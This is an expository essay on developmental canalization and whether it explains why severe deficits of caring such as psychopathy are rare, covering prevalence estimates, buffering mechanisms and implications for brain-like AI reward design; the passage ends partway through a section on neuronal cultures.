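# Developmental canalization and why severe deficits of caring are rare

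## What is canalization, and why apply it to caring?

Canalization is the tendency of development to reach the same outcome despite genetic, environmental or random disturbance. Conrad Hal Waddington, a British embryologist and geneticist, introduced the term in the early 1940s, and biologists have mostly studied it in physical traits, such as the veins of a fly's wing or the shape of a skull. Development may also buffer the capacity to care. That would help explain why few people grow up without concern for others, even though every human genome carries damaging variants, brains grow with a good deal of randomness, and many fetuses are exposed to alcohol, infection or poor nutrition. Other possible explanations are that natural selection keeps the worst variants rare, or that the number of such people seems small only because of where psychologists drew the line. The correct explanation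 would also matter to anyone who tried to build an AI with copies of human social drives.

### Waddington's valleys

Surkova, Spirov and colleagues (2009), in *Canalization of Gene Expression in the Drosophila Blastoderm*, trace canalization to two observations. Embryonic cells turn into distinct tissues rather than a continuous blend, and differences in genes and surroundings show up less in normal animals than in mutants. They quote Waddington's 1942 definition, in which natural selection adjusts development to "bring about one definite end-result regardless of minor variations in conditions". Waddington (1953), in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, wrote that roughly normal organs and tissues form even when the genotype (the organism's set of genes) or the external environment is slightly abnormal. Both definitions cover only small disturbances, so neither implies that development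 is protected against large ones.

Navis, in *Epigenetic Landscape*, describes Waddington's best-known picture of canalization, from his 1957 book *The Strategy of the Genes*. A ball sits at the top of a slope full of valleys and ridges. The ball stands for a cell, and the valleys stand for the courses its development can take. Waddington called each course a chreode, from Greek words for "necessary" and "path". A nudge sends the ball a little way up the side of its valley, and it rolls back. The higher and steeper the ridge, the larger the nudge development can absorb. Timing also matters, because a push where a valley forks can send the ball down the other branch, while the same push further along has no lasting effect.

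A companion drawing shows the slope from below as a stretched sheet, with strings running from it to pegs in the ground. The pegs represent genes, and the tension in the strings represents the chemical force the genes exert. Many interconnected strings pull each valley into shape, so the ball's path does not have to depend on any single peg.

Waddington drew all this for cells that turn into tissues. Other people have stretched it to whole organisms. In a redrawn version, *Waddington's “Epigenetic Landscape”*, the ball is an individual and the valleys are outcomes such as schizophrenia or left-handedness. Identical twins start on the same landscape, with the same odds of each outcome, and can still end up in different valleys. Caring fits this extended picture easily enough, but the picture gives no reason to think that the valley for caring is a deep one. (Some psychiatrists use "canalization"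 for entrenched habits of thought, which is a different idea.)

### What disturbs development

A mutation is a change in DNA, and people inherit most of the ones they carry. An environmental disturbance, such as an infection in the mother, a shortage of food, or a blow to the head, comes from outside the individual. Developmental noise is random variation in development that remains when genes and environment are the same. It is partly why identical twins have different fingerprints.

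*The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms* treats insensitivity to mutation, environment and noise as canalization. The older, narrower usage, as *Canalization and developmental stability of the yellow-necked mouse (Apodemus flavicollis) mandible* explains, reserves "canalization" for buffering against mutation and environment, and calls resistance to noise "developmental stability". The wider sense suits caring better, since we can't tell from a person's lack of concern for others what caused it. The three sources also interact. Genes and environment do not cause noise, but they can alter the developmental processes through which noise has its effects.

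Some evidence suggests that the same genes can guard against environmental, random, and genetic disturbances, at least in yeast. Lehner (2010), in *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast*, used data on mutations in every gene that yeast can live without. Genes that protect the cell against environmental or random change also protected it about equally well against the effects of other mutations. If this holds more generally, animals whose ancestors had to cope with environmental and random change would get some protection against mutation as a side effect. Yeast is a single-celled organism, though, so the finding may not apply to human brains.

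A population can also look uniform without buffering. *Developmental nonlinearity drives phenotypic robustness* distinguishes how often disturbances occur from how much each one changes the outcome. A street may have few burst pipes because the pipes are well insulated or because the winters are mild, and only the insulation corresponds to canalization.

*A model of developmental canalization, applied to human cranial form* makes a related distinction between canalization as a pattern in a population and canalization as a mechanism in an individual's growth. Even if uncaring people are rare in a population, it takes further argument to show that a mechanism in individual development buffers caring.

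Surkova and colleagues set a demanding standard for direct evidence of canalization. Differences between individuals must shrink during development, and the developing system itself must cause this, rather than another part of the organism or something outside it. They report that the pattern of gene activity in early fly embryos meets both requirements. For caring, the equivalent would be a finding that children come to differ less in their concern for others as they grow up, and evidence that parents, schools and the threat of punishment did not cause the change.

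### Spares and substitutes

Two of the simplest means of buffering are redundancy and degeneracy. Redundancy means having duplicate parts that do the same job, so that an organism can lose one without losing the function. Degeneracy means having structurally different parts that can produce the same result. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, argue that degeneracy is found throughout biology, from the genetic code to whole populations.

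Tieri, Grignolio and colleagues (2010), in *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, use boats to explain the difference between redundancy and degeneracy. A boat with two engines has redundancy, while one with sails and oars has degeneracy. Dirty fuel will stop both engines, but a calm stops only the sails and the oars still work. This is roughly why *Degeneracy*, a paper on how robustness relates to evolution, describes redundancy as protection against a very specific type of variation.

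Substitutes overlap only partly in function, so one can't fully replace another. A crew that loses its sail can still row home, but it arrives later. If human caring has substitutes of this sort, losing one part might leave a person with weaker or slightly odd concern for others, and a researcher who looked only for people with no concern at all would miss the damage.

Neither arrangement helps much if every signal has to pass through one narrow stage. Tieri and colleagues describe this "bow tie" shape in the immune system. About ten types of receptor detect a huge range of microbes, but their signals pass through only four adaptor molecules before reaching hundreds of genes. Knockout mice (mice that lack a gene from conception) die if the missing gene is for one of the central proteins. A caring system with many inputs and a single shared stage, such as one reward signal, would have the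 same weak point, however many backups it had before that stage.

### What counts as caring

Caring here includes concern at another's distress, attachment to particular people, parental care, and guilt over harm one has done. An individual can have some of these without the others. A rat that gathers its pups back into the nest shows parental care, but that is little evidence that it feels guilt. A man may dote on his daughter and feel nothing for the pensioners he defrauds. A severe caring deficit is a lasting near-absence of concern for the welfare of others. It is hard to say whether this man has one, and estimates of how rare the deficit is depend partly on how people like him are counted.

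Caring about other people is different from being able to work out what they think and feel. A person can misread faces and miss hints and still be upset to learn that a friend is hurt, as is true of many autistic people. A good con artist reads people well but doesn't care about them. *A model of developmental canalization* names autism spectrum disorder among the conditions that disrupted canalization underlies. If this is right, autism would be a case of decanalization, a loss of buffering that lets previously hidden differences affect the outcome. But trouble with social understanding would not show that caring had lost its buffering too.

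Behaviour is also a poor guide to how much someone cares about others. People steal and fight because they are poor, frightened, addicted, quick-tempered or keen to impress their friends, and many of them feel awful about it afterwards. Someone with no concern for others may obey the law just to avoid prison.

Psychopathy is the diagnosis nearest to a severe caring deficit. It is a personality disorder marked by lack of empathy and guilt, shallow emotion, manipulation and often antisocial conduct. A common estimate is that about 1% of the general population has it. Clinicians count conduct as well as emotional features, so a cold but orderly person can fall short of the diagnosis, and reckless behavior can bring someone with some warmth closer to it.

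For children and adolescents, researchers use the narrower concept of callous-unemotional (CU) traits, which are low guilt, low empathy and shallow emotion. CU traits are more relevant here because they leave out most of the rule-breaking. However, they come in degrees, and a child who scores high on them has less concern for others than most children, but not necessarily very little. A high score in childhood also does not determine what the person will be like as an adult.

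### The argument from rarity

No author appears to have set out the whole argument from the rarity of uncaring people to the buffering of caring. The following is a reconstruction:

1. Disturbances to development are common. Everyone carries damaging mutations, every brain grows with some noise, and many children suffer harm before birth or soon after.
2. If caring hung on a few finely tuned parts, disturbances this common would leave many people without it.
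3. Few people lack it.
4. So development buffers caring.

The trouble starts with the word "few" in the second premise. Suppose that caring needs $n$ genes, that each is out of action in a fraction $p$ of people, independently of the others, and that the loss of any one abolishes caring. The share of people who lack caring is then

$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

which is close to $np$ when $np$ is small. Take five genes, each out of action in one person in 10,000 (these numbers are invented). About one person in 2,000 would lack caring. That is rare, and there is no buffering in the model at all. A trait that depends on very few genes can be completely fragile and still fail seldom, because mutations seldom happen to hit it.

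With 500 such genes the share rises to about 5%, and now rarity would call for an explanation. Give each of the 500 a spare that fails just as often and independently, and the share falls to about one in 200,000. (The boat with dirty fuel is the reason to distrust that last figure: duplicates often fail together.)

So the argument requires caring to depend either on many parts or on parts that disturbances push out of their working range much more often than mutation destroys a gene. The second may be true if the parts are "finely tuned", since ordinary noise and illness could push a part with a narrow working range outside it in many people. It seems plausible that caring depends on many genes, given how much of the brain it must involve, but this is an additional premise that doesn't follow from the rarity of severe deficits.

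Another problem with inferring buffering from rarity is that selection may keep $p$ low. If people with a severe caring deficit tend to leave fewer descendants, variants that cause it will stay rare even though each has its full harmful effect in whoever carries it. In Waddington's account, selection instead shapes development so that variants have less effect. Both processes leave few people affected, and both could be at work at once.

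Severe deficits of caring may also be rare because of how they are defined. If concern for others varies smoothly, as height does, and clinicians label only the far low end of the range, then the labeled group is small because of where they set the cutoff. A low enough cutoff for height would likewise make "very short" people rare, but that rarity would not be evidence about how children grow.

Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to disturbances of the sizes and kinds that people commonly experience. It leaves open how a much worse disturbance, or a new kind, would affect caring.

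### Two opposed inferences about AI

The possibility of something new matters for AI. Brain-like AI is a hypothetical AI that uses the brain's learning methods with a reward function, a rule written by engineers that scores what happens to the system as good or bad for it. The engineers might try to copy human social drives into that function. An innate drive is a reward or reaction that the genome builds in and that later learning works on. Discomfort at a baby's cry may be one.

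If development buffers caring against damaged genes, chance differences in brain wiring and rough childhoods, then a great many slightly different brains can produce it. The rarity of uncaring people would then be encouraging for engineers trying to copy the drives behind caring, because the copy would only need to be roughly right.

The tolerance may instead belong to separate evolved machinery, such as spare genes and chemical feedback, which steers a growing brain towards the right drives and corrects it when it strays. If so, engineers who wrote the drives as code would copy the spot where the ball came to rest in Waddington's picture, but leave out the valley that guided it there. A small error in their version would go uncorrected, and learning might make it worse.

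The disagreement is about whether the tolerance for error comes from how the brain grows or from what the child later experiences. Suppose someone could set a newborn's social drives slightly wrong, after the brain had made its own corrections. If the child still came to care about people, through learning and company, the tolerance would come from those later experiences, and an AI that learned in a similar way might share it. If the child did not, the protection would have come from brain growth, which an AI doesn't go through. Counting uncaring people can't decide between the two inferences, because both cases are compatible with the same number of them.

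The kinds of error an AI project would make also matter. Human ancestors always faced mutation, infection and hunger, so selection could favour development that coped with them. It had no chance to do the same for an error like a missing term in a reward function. Lehner's yeast results give some reason to hope that buffering against one kind of disturbance extends to others, but they concern mutations, harsh conditions and random fluctuations, all of which yeast cells had encountered before.

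## How rare is a severe lack of caring?

The argument from rarity depends on how many people have little or no concern for others, but surveys don't measure this. Researchers have instead estimated how common psychopathy is, which overlaps with a severe lack of caring but also includes many other traits. Their estimates for adults outside prison range from zero to 21%.

Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, pooled 15 studies of 11,497 adults and put the overall rate at 4.5%. In the studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) or its short version, the rate was 1.2%. The PCL-R is a score from 0 to 40 that a trained rater gives after interviewing someone and reading the person's files, and it is the standard measure of psychopathy in prisons. The estimates also varied with sex and with where the researchers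 found their participants:

| Group | Estimated rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| PCL-R or its short version | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0–5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Workers in certain organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6–15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5–5.9% |

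The intervals are wide and many overlap. Only six studies gave usable figures by sex, and the estimate for organisations comes from three studies with 668 people in total.

Students make up seven of the 16 samples, and their rate is about four times that of community samples. This gap more likely comes from how young people answer questionnaires, or from which students volunteer, than from a difference in how their brains develop. When Sanz-García and colleagues analysed instrument and type of sample together, the type of sample still predicted the rate, while the effect of the instrument narrowly missed statistical significance. So the low rate found with the PCL-R may partly reflect whom researchers tested with it.

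### Why the instruments disagree

Most of the studies that didn't use the PCL-R relied on self-report questionnaires. Some of these include questions about traits that have little to do with caring. The Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised (PPI-R), for instance, covers fearlessness, social influence and calm under stress. A surgeon could score high on all three and still be devoted to her patients.

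The cut-offs differ too. Many questionnaires have no validated cut-off, so researchers set one some distance above the average score. In *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) point out that if scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about 6.7% of people must fall above a cut-off 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, whatever they are like. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread.) The highest rate in the meta-analysis, 21%, came from a study that used this cut-off on the PPI-R with 261 purchasing and supply professionals in Australia.

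In its own study, the same team gave a 240-question personality test to 682 Spanish adults and expressed six definitions of psychopathy in terms of the traits the test measures. Under most of these definitions, people counted as clinical cases if they scored at least one standard deviation from average, in the psychopathic direction, on roughly three quarters of the relevant traits. The rate was between 0 and 1.0% depending on the definition, with an average of 0.55%. When only about 60% of the traits were required, the average was 1.65%. Men and women did not differ significantly, but with so few cases the study could easily have missed a real difference.

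These rates are probably somewhat too low. Psychology students recruited the participants from their relatives and friends, and people with no concern for others may be less inclined to do a student a favour. They may also lie about themselves more readily than most people.

The best-known survey of a representative sample is *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population of Great Britain* (Coid, Yang and colleagues, 2009). It assessed 638 people aged 16 to 74 in England, Wales and Scotland with the 12-item short version of the PCL-R. The survey found a rate of psychopathy of 0.6%, with a confidence interval of 0.2% to 1.6%. In a sample of this size, 0.6% is about four people. The figure depends on a lenient cut-off of 13 points, which other researchers use for possible or "subclinical" psychopathy. With the usual cut-off of 18, the rate falls to about 0.1%.

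Two other community studies using the PCL-R or its short version found 0.2% and 0.9%, and Sanz-García and colleagues calculate a weighted average of 0.27% for the three. The pooled 1.2% is higher at least partly because it also includes 203 American managers and executives. Household surveys leave out prisoners, and 15.7% of the men and 10.3% of the women in the PCL-R's North American prison samples reached the cut-off. Even so, one in several hundred seems a better guess than one in 22 for the share of ordinary adults who would reach it.

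### What a PCL-R score leaves out

Robert Hare, a Canadian psychologist, developed the PCL-R by studying prisoners. He drew on Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist who argued in the 1940s that psychopathy is a matter of personality and that many psychopaths never commit a crime. The checklist gives crime more weight than Cleckley did. Raters score each of its 20 items 0, 1 or 2, and three items concern juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and the variety of a person's offences.

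Four of the 20 items concern emotion, such as remorse and empathy, and another four concern dealings with other people, such as lying and manipulation. Lifestyle and antisocial conduct have five items each, and two items, on promiscuity and short marriages, belong to no group. A woman might feel nothing for anyone and manipulate everyone she meets, yet pay her bills, plan ahead and never break the law. She could score 16 points on the emotional and interpersonal items, at two points each, and up to 4 more on the two ungrouped items. Her maximum of 20 is well short of the usual cut-off of 30.

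A thief who gets full marks on everything except the four emotional items scores 32, so he counts as a psychopath even if the rater thinks his remorse and empathy are entirely normal. Few real people will have such uneven scores, because the groups of items tend to go together, but milder versions of both cases must be fairly common. Adding uncaring people without a record would raise the count and removing offenders who do care would lower it, but it isn't clear which correction would be larger.

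Researchers use different cut-off scores for psychopathy, 30 in the United States and 25 in Europe, according to *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, a pilot study of 35 men. One of the men scored at least 30 and another four scored between 25 and 29, so the rate of psychopathy in this group is 3% by the American cut-off and 14% by the European one.

### A separate kind of person, or one end of a range?

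If psychopathy were a distinct condition, as Down's syndrome is, researchers could in principle find the correct place for the cut-off. Psychologists look for such conditions with taxometric analysis, a set of statistical tests for whether scores come from two kinds of people or from one population that varies by degree. In one test, they rank people by some measures of psychopathy, split the ranking at many points, and compare the average score on another measure above and below each split. If there are two kinds of people, the difference should peak at the split that best separates them, whereas there should be no such peak if people differ only by degree.

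Guay, Ruscio and colleagues (2007), in *A Taxometric Analysis of the Latent Structure of Psychopathy*, ran these tests on the PCL-R scores of 4,865 male prisoners in Canada and the United States. They also simulated sets of prisoners, some with a hidden category of psychopaths and some without. The curves from the real prisoners looked much more like those from the simulations without a category. The team also found no sign of a category when they analyzed the emotional items alone or split the prisoners by security level and ethnic group. Hare, who had proposed the cut-off of 30, was a co-author.

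Four earlier studies had reported a category rather than a continuum, but Guay and colleagues argue that flaws in method could explain all four results. In one study, the researchers added 60 young offenders to a sample of mostly schoolchildren to improve their chances of finding a category, but mixing such different groups can make a category appear where none exists. Later work has mostly supported a continuum, including a study of women by Guay's team and *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents*, which applied the same kind of test to young people.

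A prison is a good place to look for a distinct category of psychopaths, since 19% of these men scored 30 or more. The failure to find one there is fairly strong evidence against a large, uniform group, but weaker evidence against small groups. If a rare mutation abolished concern for others in one person in 50,000, tests like these would not distinguish the few carriers from other people at the low end of the continuum.

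Any rate of high callous-unemotional (CU) traits in children also depends on where researchers put the cut-off. The nearest equivalent in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual is "limited prosocial emotions". Clinicians can record it only in a child who already has conduct disorder (a persistent pattern of aggression or serious rule-breaking), so a cold but well-behaved child doesn't qualify. There is therefore no single rate for children to compare with the adult figures.

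Even if caring varies along a continuum, development could still buffer it strongly, because buffering can reduce differences of degree between people without eliminating them.

### What the rate can and can't reveal

On a normal distribution, 1.2% of people lie more than 2.26 standard deviations from the mean in one direction, and 4.5% lie more than 1.70 away. The two headline figures from the meta-analysis could therefore describe identical populations if one group of researchers set the cutoff about half a standard deviation further out than the other. Similarly, if men and women varied equally widely, a gap of about half a standard deviation between their averages would be enough to produce rates of 7.9% in men and 2.9% in women.

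Suppose that some loss of buffering makes people differ from one another 25% more than before, while the average and the line stay the same. The line was 2.26 standard deviations from the average. Measured in the new, larger standard deviations, it is only 2.26/1.25 = 1.81 away, and about 3.5% of people fall beyond it, almost three times as many as before. If researchers saw a rise like this after a known disturbance, with the average unchanged, it would be decent evidence that buffering had weakened.

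A single rate doesn't allow the same inference. Suppose two towns measure concern for others on the same scale, and the average in each is 100. In the first town, the standard deviation is 10, and psychologists call anyone below about 77 severely uncaring. In the second, the standard deviation is 25, and the line is at about 44. In both towns, 1.2% of people fall below the line, but people in the first town are far more alike. Some of those classed as severely uncaring there have three quarters of the average concern, while everyone classed that way in the second town has less than half.

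Knowing the spread would not settle the matter either. Write $s$ for the typical size of the disturbances that people meet, $b$ for the fraction of each disturbance that development lets through, and $d$ for the distance from the average to the line. In the simplest model the spread is $b \times s$, and the share of people with a deficit is

$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{d}{b\,s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $x$ standard deviations above its mean. Stronger buffering means a smaller $b$. A survey gives the value of the whole expression, and many combinations of $d$, $b$ and $s$ produce it. Strong buffering against large disturbances looks exactly like weak buffering against small ones.

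When a questionnaire sets its cutoff by the spread of scores, the share of people past the cutoff can't be used to measure buffering. If the cutoff is always 1.5 standard deviations from the mean of the people surveyed, then $d$ shrinks whenever $b$ does, and the rate is 6.7% at every level of buffering.

Real psychopathy scores don't follow a normal curve, so the 3.5% is only an illustration. According to *Psychopathy statistics and facts* (2020), a fact sheet from the information organisation Psychopathy Is, roughly 70% of people have no psychopathic traits. Scores on a checklist of these traits therefore pile up near zero. Concern for others might still follow something like a bell curve, but the checklist is a poor way to find out because it doesn't distinguish ordinary concern from exceptional concern.

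The choice of instrument also matters for the argument about fragile genes. The previous section's unbuffered model used an invented failure rate of one person in 10,000 for each gene. Under that model, caring could depend on up to about 460 essential genes if 4.5% of people lack it, about 120 if 1.2% do, and 27 if 0.27% do. Someone who believes that caring depends on a few hundred such genes would need buffering, or something else, to explain the lowest rate but not the highest.

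A measure of caring with its own units would help. One candidate is social discounting, the tendency to value a benefit to someone else less as that person becomes more socially distant, from a close friend to a stranger. Researchers can measure it by asking how much money people would give up so that someone else gets some. *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* compared people who scored above the 95th percentile on a psychopathy questionnaire with similar people who scored lower. The high scorers discounted other people's welfare more. The 95th percentile is again a cutoff set by rank, so the study doesn't measure how common a severe lack of caring is. Giving the same task to a large representative sample could show how widely people vary, and how many put almost no value on anyone else's welfare.

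### Does caring fail less often than other things?

Comparing a severe lack of caring with other conditions might avoid some of these problems. If caring fails much less often than other products of brain development, that would be a reason to suspect it has some special protection.

The available comparison comes from the organization Psychopathy Is, which describes psychopathy as about as common as autism and twice as common as schizophrenia. If so, caring develops no more reliably than the abilities those conditions affect.

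However, the ranking depends on which rate for psychopathy one uses. Suppose that it assumes the familiar estimate of 1%, which would put schizophrenia at about 0.5%. Then schizophrenia is five times as common as psychopathy by the stricter cut-off in the British survey, and psychopathy is nine times as common as schizophrenia by the pooled 4.5%. Autism is a moving target as well, since recorded rates have risen as clinicians have widened the diagnosis and looked harder for it. (Some researchers also explain schizophrenia and autism as results of decanalization, in which case they are odd benchmarks for normal buffering.)

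Intellectual disability is closer in form to a severe caring deficit, because it too lies at the low end of something that varies by degree. The usual criterion is an IQ of about 70 or below, together with trouble managing everyday life. Test designers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 70 is two standard deviations below average. On a normal curve, about 2.3% of people fall below that score, whether or not they have trouble with everyday life. If psychologists also drew the line for uncaring people at two standard deviations, they would get the same 2.3%. The two conditions would then be equally common by definition, even if development buffered one far more strongly than the other.

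## How does development reach the same result despite disturbance?

Much of what biologists know about canalization comes from experiments that overwhelmed it. For his 1953 paper, Waddington heated fruit-fly pupae for a few hours and examined the wings of the adults. Normal wings have short cross-veins that connect the long ones. About 40% of the heated flies had a broken or missing cross-vein. Waddington bred from these flies, heated their offspring, and repeated this each generation. The share with broken veins rose, and after more than a dozen generations a few flies had them without heating. He bred from those few and produced stocks in which the broken vein was common at ordinary temperatures. He named the process genetic assimilation.

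He got a similar result with ether vapour. Some flies exposed to it as embryos grew wing-like structures in place of halteres, the small balancing organs behind the wings. After about 20 generations of selection, some flies grew these structures without any ether.

Selection can change a stock only if its members differ in ways that their offspring inherit. Waddington's flies had nearly identical wings before he heated them. In his interpretation, they already carried genetic differences that could affect the cross-vein but had no visible effect at normal temperatures. Geneticists now call such differences cryptic genetic variation. Heat made their effects visible, and selection then combined enough of these variants in individual flies that the effect appeared without heat.

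Other geneticists preferred a simpler explanation. Suppose that many genes each push a fly slightly towards a broken vein, that the vein breaks only when the total push passes a threshold, and that heat lowers this threshold. If the threshold is normally four standard deviations above the average push, about one unheated fly in 30,000 has a broken vein. If selection raises the average by three standard deviations, 16% of unheated flies have one. Apart from the 40%, nobody measured figures like these in Waddington's flies. Waddington thought this explanation was a children's version of his own. The two overlap, because differences in the total push don't show in the wing as long as the total stays below the threshold. But a threshold doesn't require machinery that detects and corrects errors, so the fly experiments are weak evidence for such machinery.

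In 2017, however, Fanti and colleagues repeated the heating experiment and sequenced the flies' DNA. They traced the altered wings to new mutations, including insertions of transposons, stretches of DNA that can copy or move themselves around the genome. The heat had activated the transposons and, in those flies at least, had created new genetic differences rather than revealing existing ones.

### Chaperones, spares and feedback

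The same doubt applies to the best-known candidate for a buffering gene, the one that encodes Hsp90. Hsp90 is a chaperone, a protein that helps other proteins fold into their working shapes, so a slightly defective protein may still do its job. Rutherford and Lindquist (1998), in *Hsp90 as a capacitor for morphological evolution*, studied flies with one faulty copy of the Hsp90 gene, and also fed normal flies a drug that blocks the protein. A small share of the flies developed deformed eyes, legs, wings or bristles. The type of deformity depended on the stock the flies came from, as expected if each stock carried its own hidden variants. After several generations of selection, the deformities became common and persisted even in flies with normal Hsp90.

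Heat damages many proteins at once and gives chaperones more work, so a shortage of free Hsp90 could also explain what happened to Waddington's flies. However, Suliman, Ben-David and Shifman (2014), in *Chromatin regulators, phenotypic robustness, and autism risk*, point to later work in which Hsp90 prevented variation by suppressing transposons. If that is the main effect, flies without enough Hsp90 differ because they have new mutations. Hsp90 would still protect development, but by preventing mutations, which wouldn't explain how people stay healthy with the damaging variants they already carry.

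Duplicates give clearer evidence that development can tolerate existing damage. Arcuschin, Pinkasz and Schor (2023), in *Mechanisms of robustness in gene regulatory networks involved in neural development*, describe several in the growing nervous system. Mice have two related genes, Gsx1 and Gsx2, that help decide whether cells in part of the forebrain become neurons or supporting cells, and each can partly cover for the other. Some genes also have duplicate switches. The zebrafish gene Krox20, for example, has at least six stretches of DNA that control when it turns on in the hindbrain. Deleting one lowers the gene's activity a little, but a drastic drop requires losing two.

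A backup gene can help when the other gene stops working, but not when the other gene makes a harmful protein. The human genes TUBB2A and TUBB2B make similar building blocks for the internal scaffolding of neurons, and each can partly make up for the loss of the other. But some mutations produce a protein that interferes with the scaffolding, and a healthy second gene can't prevent the resulting malformations of the cortex.

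These systems also show degeneracy, which Edelman and Gally distinguished from redundancy. In one part of the fly's nervous system, most of the astrocytes (a type of supporting cell) descend from one group of precursor cells. When that group produces too few or too many, other groups with different origins adjust their output, so the adult total stays about the same. Arcuschin and colleagues note that nobody knows how the other groups do this.

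When a mutation breaks a gene, related genes sometimes become more active and compensate for the loss. To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene into messenger RNA. If a mutation puts a stop signal too early in the message, the cell usually destroys the message. El-Brolosy, Stainier and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, found that this destruction can trigger the response in related genes. They worked with zebrafish and mouse cells, and compared mutations that left a faulty message with mutations that stopped the cell from making any message. Only the faulty messages triggered the response, and fish that made no message tended to have worse defects. So breaking a gene partway through can do less harm than removing it entirely. This makes the gene-removal experiments on caring in voles and mice harder to interpret. If an animal without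 a gene behaves normally, the gene may be unimportant, or related genes may have compensated for its loss.

Feedback corrects errors more directly. The protein Sonic hedgehog spreads through the embryo's future spinal cord, and the amount that reaches a cell determines which type it becomes. Cells that detect the protein make more of its receptor, which draws it into the cell and destroys it, so a surplus speeds up its own removal. In the mouse cortex, small RNA molecules keep the level of the protein cyclin D1 steady through a similar loop. When researchers blocked these RNAs, the average level of cyclin D1 rose, its level varied more, and fewer cells became neurons. The greater variation is what one would expect from a loss of buffering.

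Development can also be robust with no spare, substitute or feedback, if the relation between a gene's dose and its effect flattens out. A simple curve of this kind is

$$y=\frac{d}{K+d},$$

where $d$ is the dose, with 1 as the normal amount, and $K$ is the dose that gives half the maximum effect. Take $K=0.1$. The normal dose gives an effect of 0.91, and half the dose gives 0.83, so someone who loses one of two copies of the gene loses only about 8% of its effect. The curve is steeper at the lower dose, though. A small random change in dose now alters the outcome more than three times as much as it did before. People with one copy would be close to normal on average but would differ more from one another.

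*Developmental nonlinearity drives phenotypic robustness* reports something similar in mice. The researchers bred animals with different amounts of Fgf8, a signalling protein that shapes the face. Skull shape changed little across the flat part of the curve relating it to Fgf8, but on the steep part it changed and became more variable. Fgf8 levels didn't vary more in the mice whose skulls varied more. The shape of the curve explained the difference, so the team didn't need to assume the mutation had broken a separate buffering system.

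Mice with only one working copy of a gene so often look normal that, as Suliman and colleagues mention, researchers frequently use them as the healthy comparison group. Yet a buffer can weaken without any visible sign. In the mouse embryo, a loop of DNA helps bring the sonic hedgehog gene close to a distant switch that controls it. Mice without the loop had slightly lower gene activity but normal bodies. However, partial damage to the switch lowered the gene's activity more in mice without the loop than in mice with it. A population could likewise lose some of its protection and show no change until a second disturbance occurred.

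### Can buffering evolve without selection for it?

Waddington believed that natural selection builds canalization by favouring animals that reliably reach the best form. If he was right, robust caring would be a sign that reliable caring had helped our ancestors survive or reproduce. Siegal and Bergman (2002), in *Waddington's canalization revisited*, used a computer model to show that canalization can arise without this kind of selection.

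Their model, which they adapted from earlier work by Andreas Wagner, represents an embryo as a set of genes that turn one another on and off. A list of numbers, the state vector $S(t)$, records how active each gene is at step $t$. A matrix $W$ records the interactions, with $w_{ij}$ as the effect of gene $j$ on gene $i$. A positive number means that $j$ activates $i$, and a negative one that it represses it. At each step, every gene adds up the influences on it:

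$$S_i(t+1)=f\left(\sum_j w_{ij}\,S_j(t)\right).$$

The function $f$ turns a clearly positive sum into roughly 1 (on) and a clearly negative sum into roughly −1 (off). Development starts from a given state and runs until the pattern stops changing, and this final pattern is the adult form. If the pattern never settles, the embryo dies.

A model with two genes is enough to show how this works. Each gene activates itself with a weight of 1 and represses the other with a weight of −2. On counts as 1, off counts as −1, and the sign of a gene's weighted sum determines its next state. If the first gene starts on and the second off, the first gene's sum is $1\times 1+(-2)\times(-1)=3$, so it stays on, and the second's is −3, so it stays off. This stable pattern is the adult form. Deleting the first gene's effect on itself lowers its sum from 3 to 2, which is still positive, so the adult form is the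 same. But if both genes start on in the original network, each sum is −1 and both switch off. At the next step each sum is 1 and both switch on again, and they keep alternating forever.

Siegal and Bergman let populations of larger networks mutate and reproduce for many generations. In some runs, networks left more offspring the closer their final pattern came to a chosen optimum. In others, networks only had to settle into a pattern, and it didn't matter which. They then mutated the evolved networks and checked how much the final patterns changed. Networks became less sensitive to mutation even when there was no optimum, and those with more connections between genes became the least sensitive.

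The likely reason is that a network close to a tipping point often has offspring that never settle into a stable pattern, and these offspring die. The surviving lineages tend to have sums well away from zero, and mutations in such networks seldom change the final pattern. Selection for reaching any stable pattern therefore also protects the particular pattern a network reaches.

The model makes it more plausible that the development of caring is buffered, since the brain depends on large, densely connected gene networks, and in the model such networks gain some robustness without selection for it. This also weakens the argument that if caring is robust, its robustness must have had an evolutionary benefit. The model gives no reason to expect development to favour caring over indifference, because a network that settled on an indifferent pattern would be just as well protected against mutations.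 It is also very simple and leaves out cells, tissues and experience, all of which caring depends on.

In a later paper, the same two researchers disabled genes in simulated networks one at a time. Disabling most of them released hidden variation, although none had evolved as a buffer, so Hsp90 may be less unusual than it seemed. *A model of developmental canalization, applied to human cranial form* argues that in real organisms, too, a variant can make development less stable without damaging a system that evolved for stability.

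### Disturbing a developing brain

Most of these examples concern body parts or single proteins. Three studies looked for canalization in brain tissue and found it to different degrees.

In *Canalization of genetic and pharmacological perturbations in developing primary neuronal activity patterns* (2016), Charlesworth, Morton and colleagues grew neurons from the hippocampus (a brain region involved in memory) of mouse embryos on grids of 59 electrodes. They recorded the neurons' electrical activity twice a week for up to four weeks. Normal cultures start out silent, begin to fire in bursts over the first two weeks, and then settle into a steady, synchronised rhythm.

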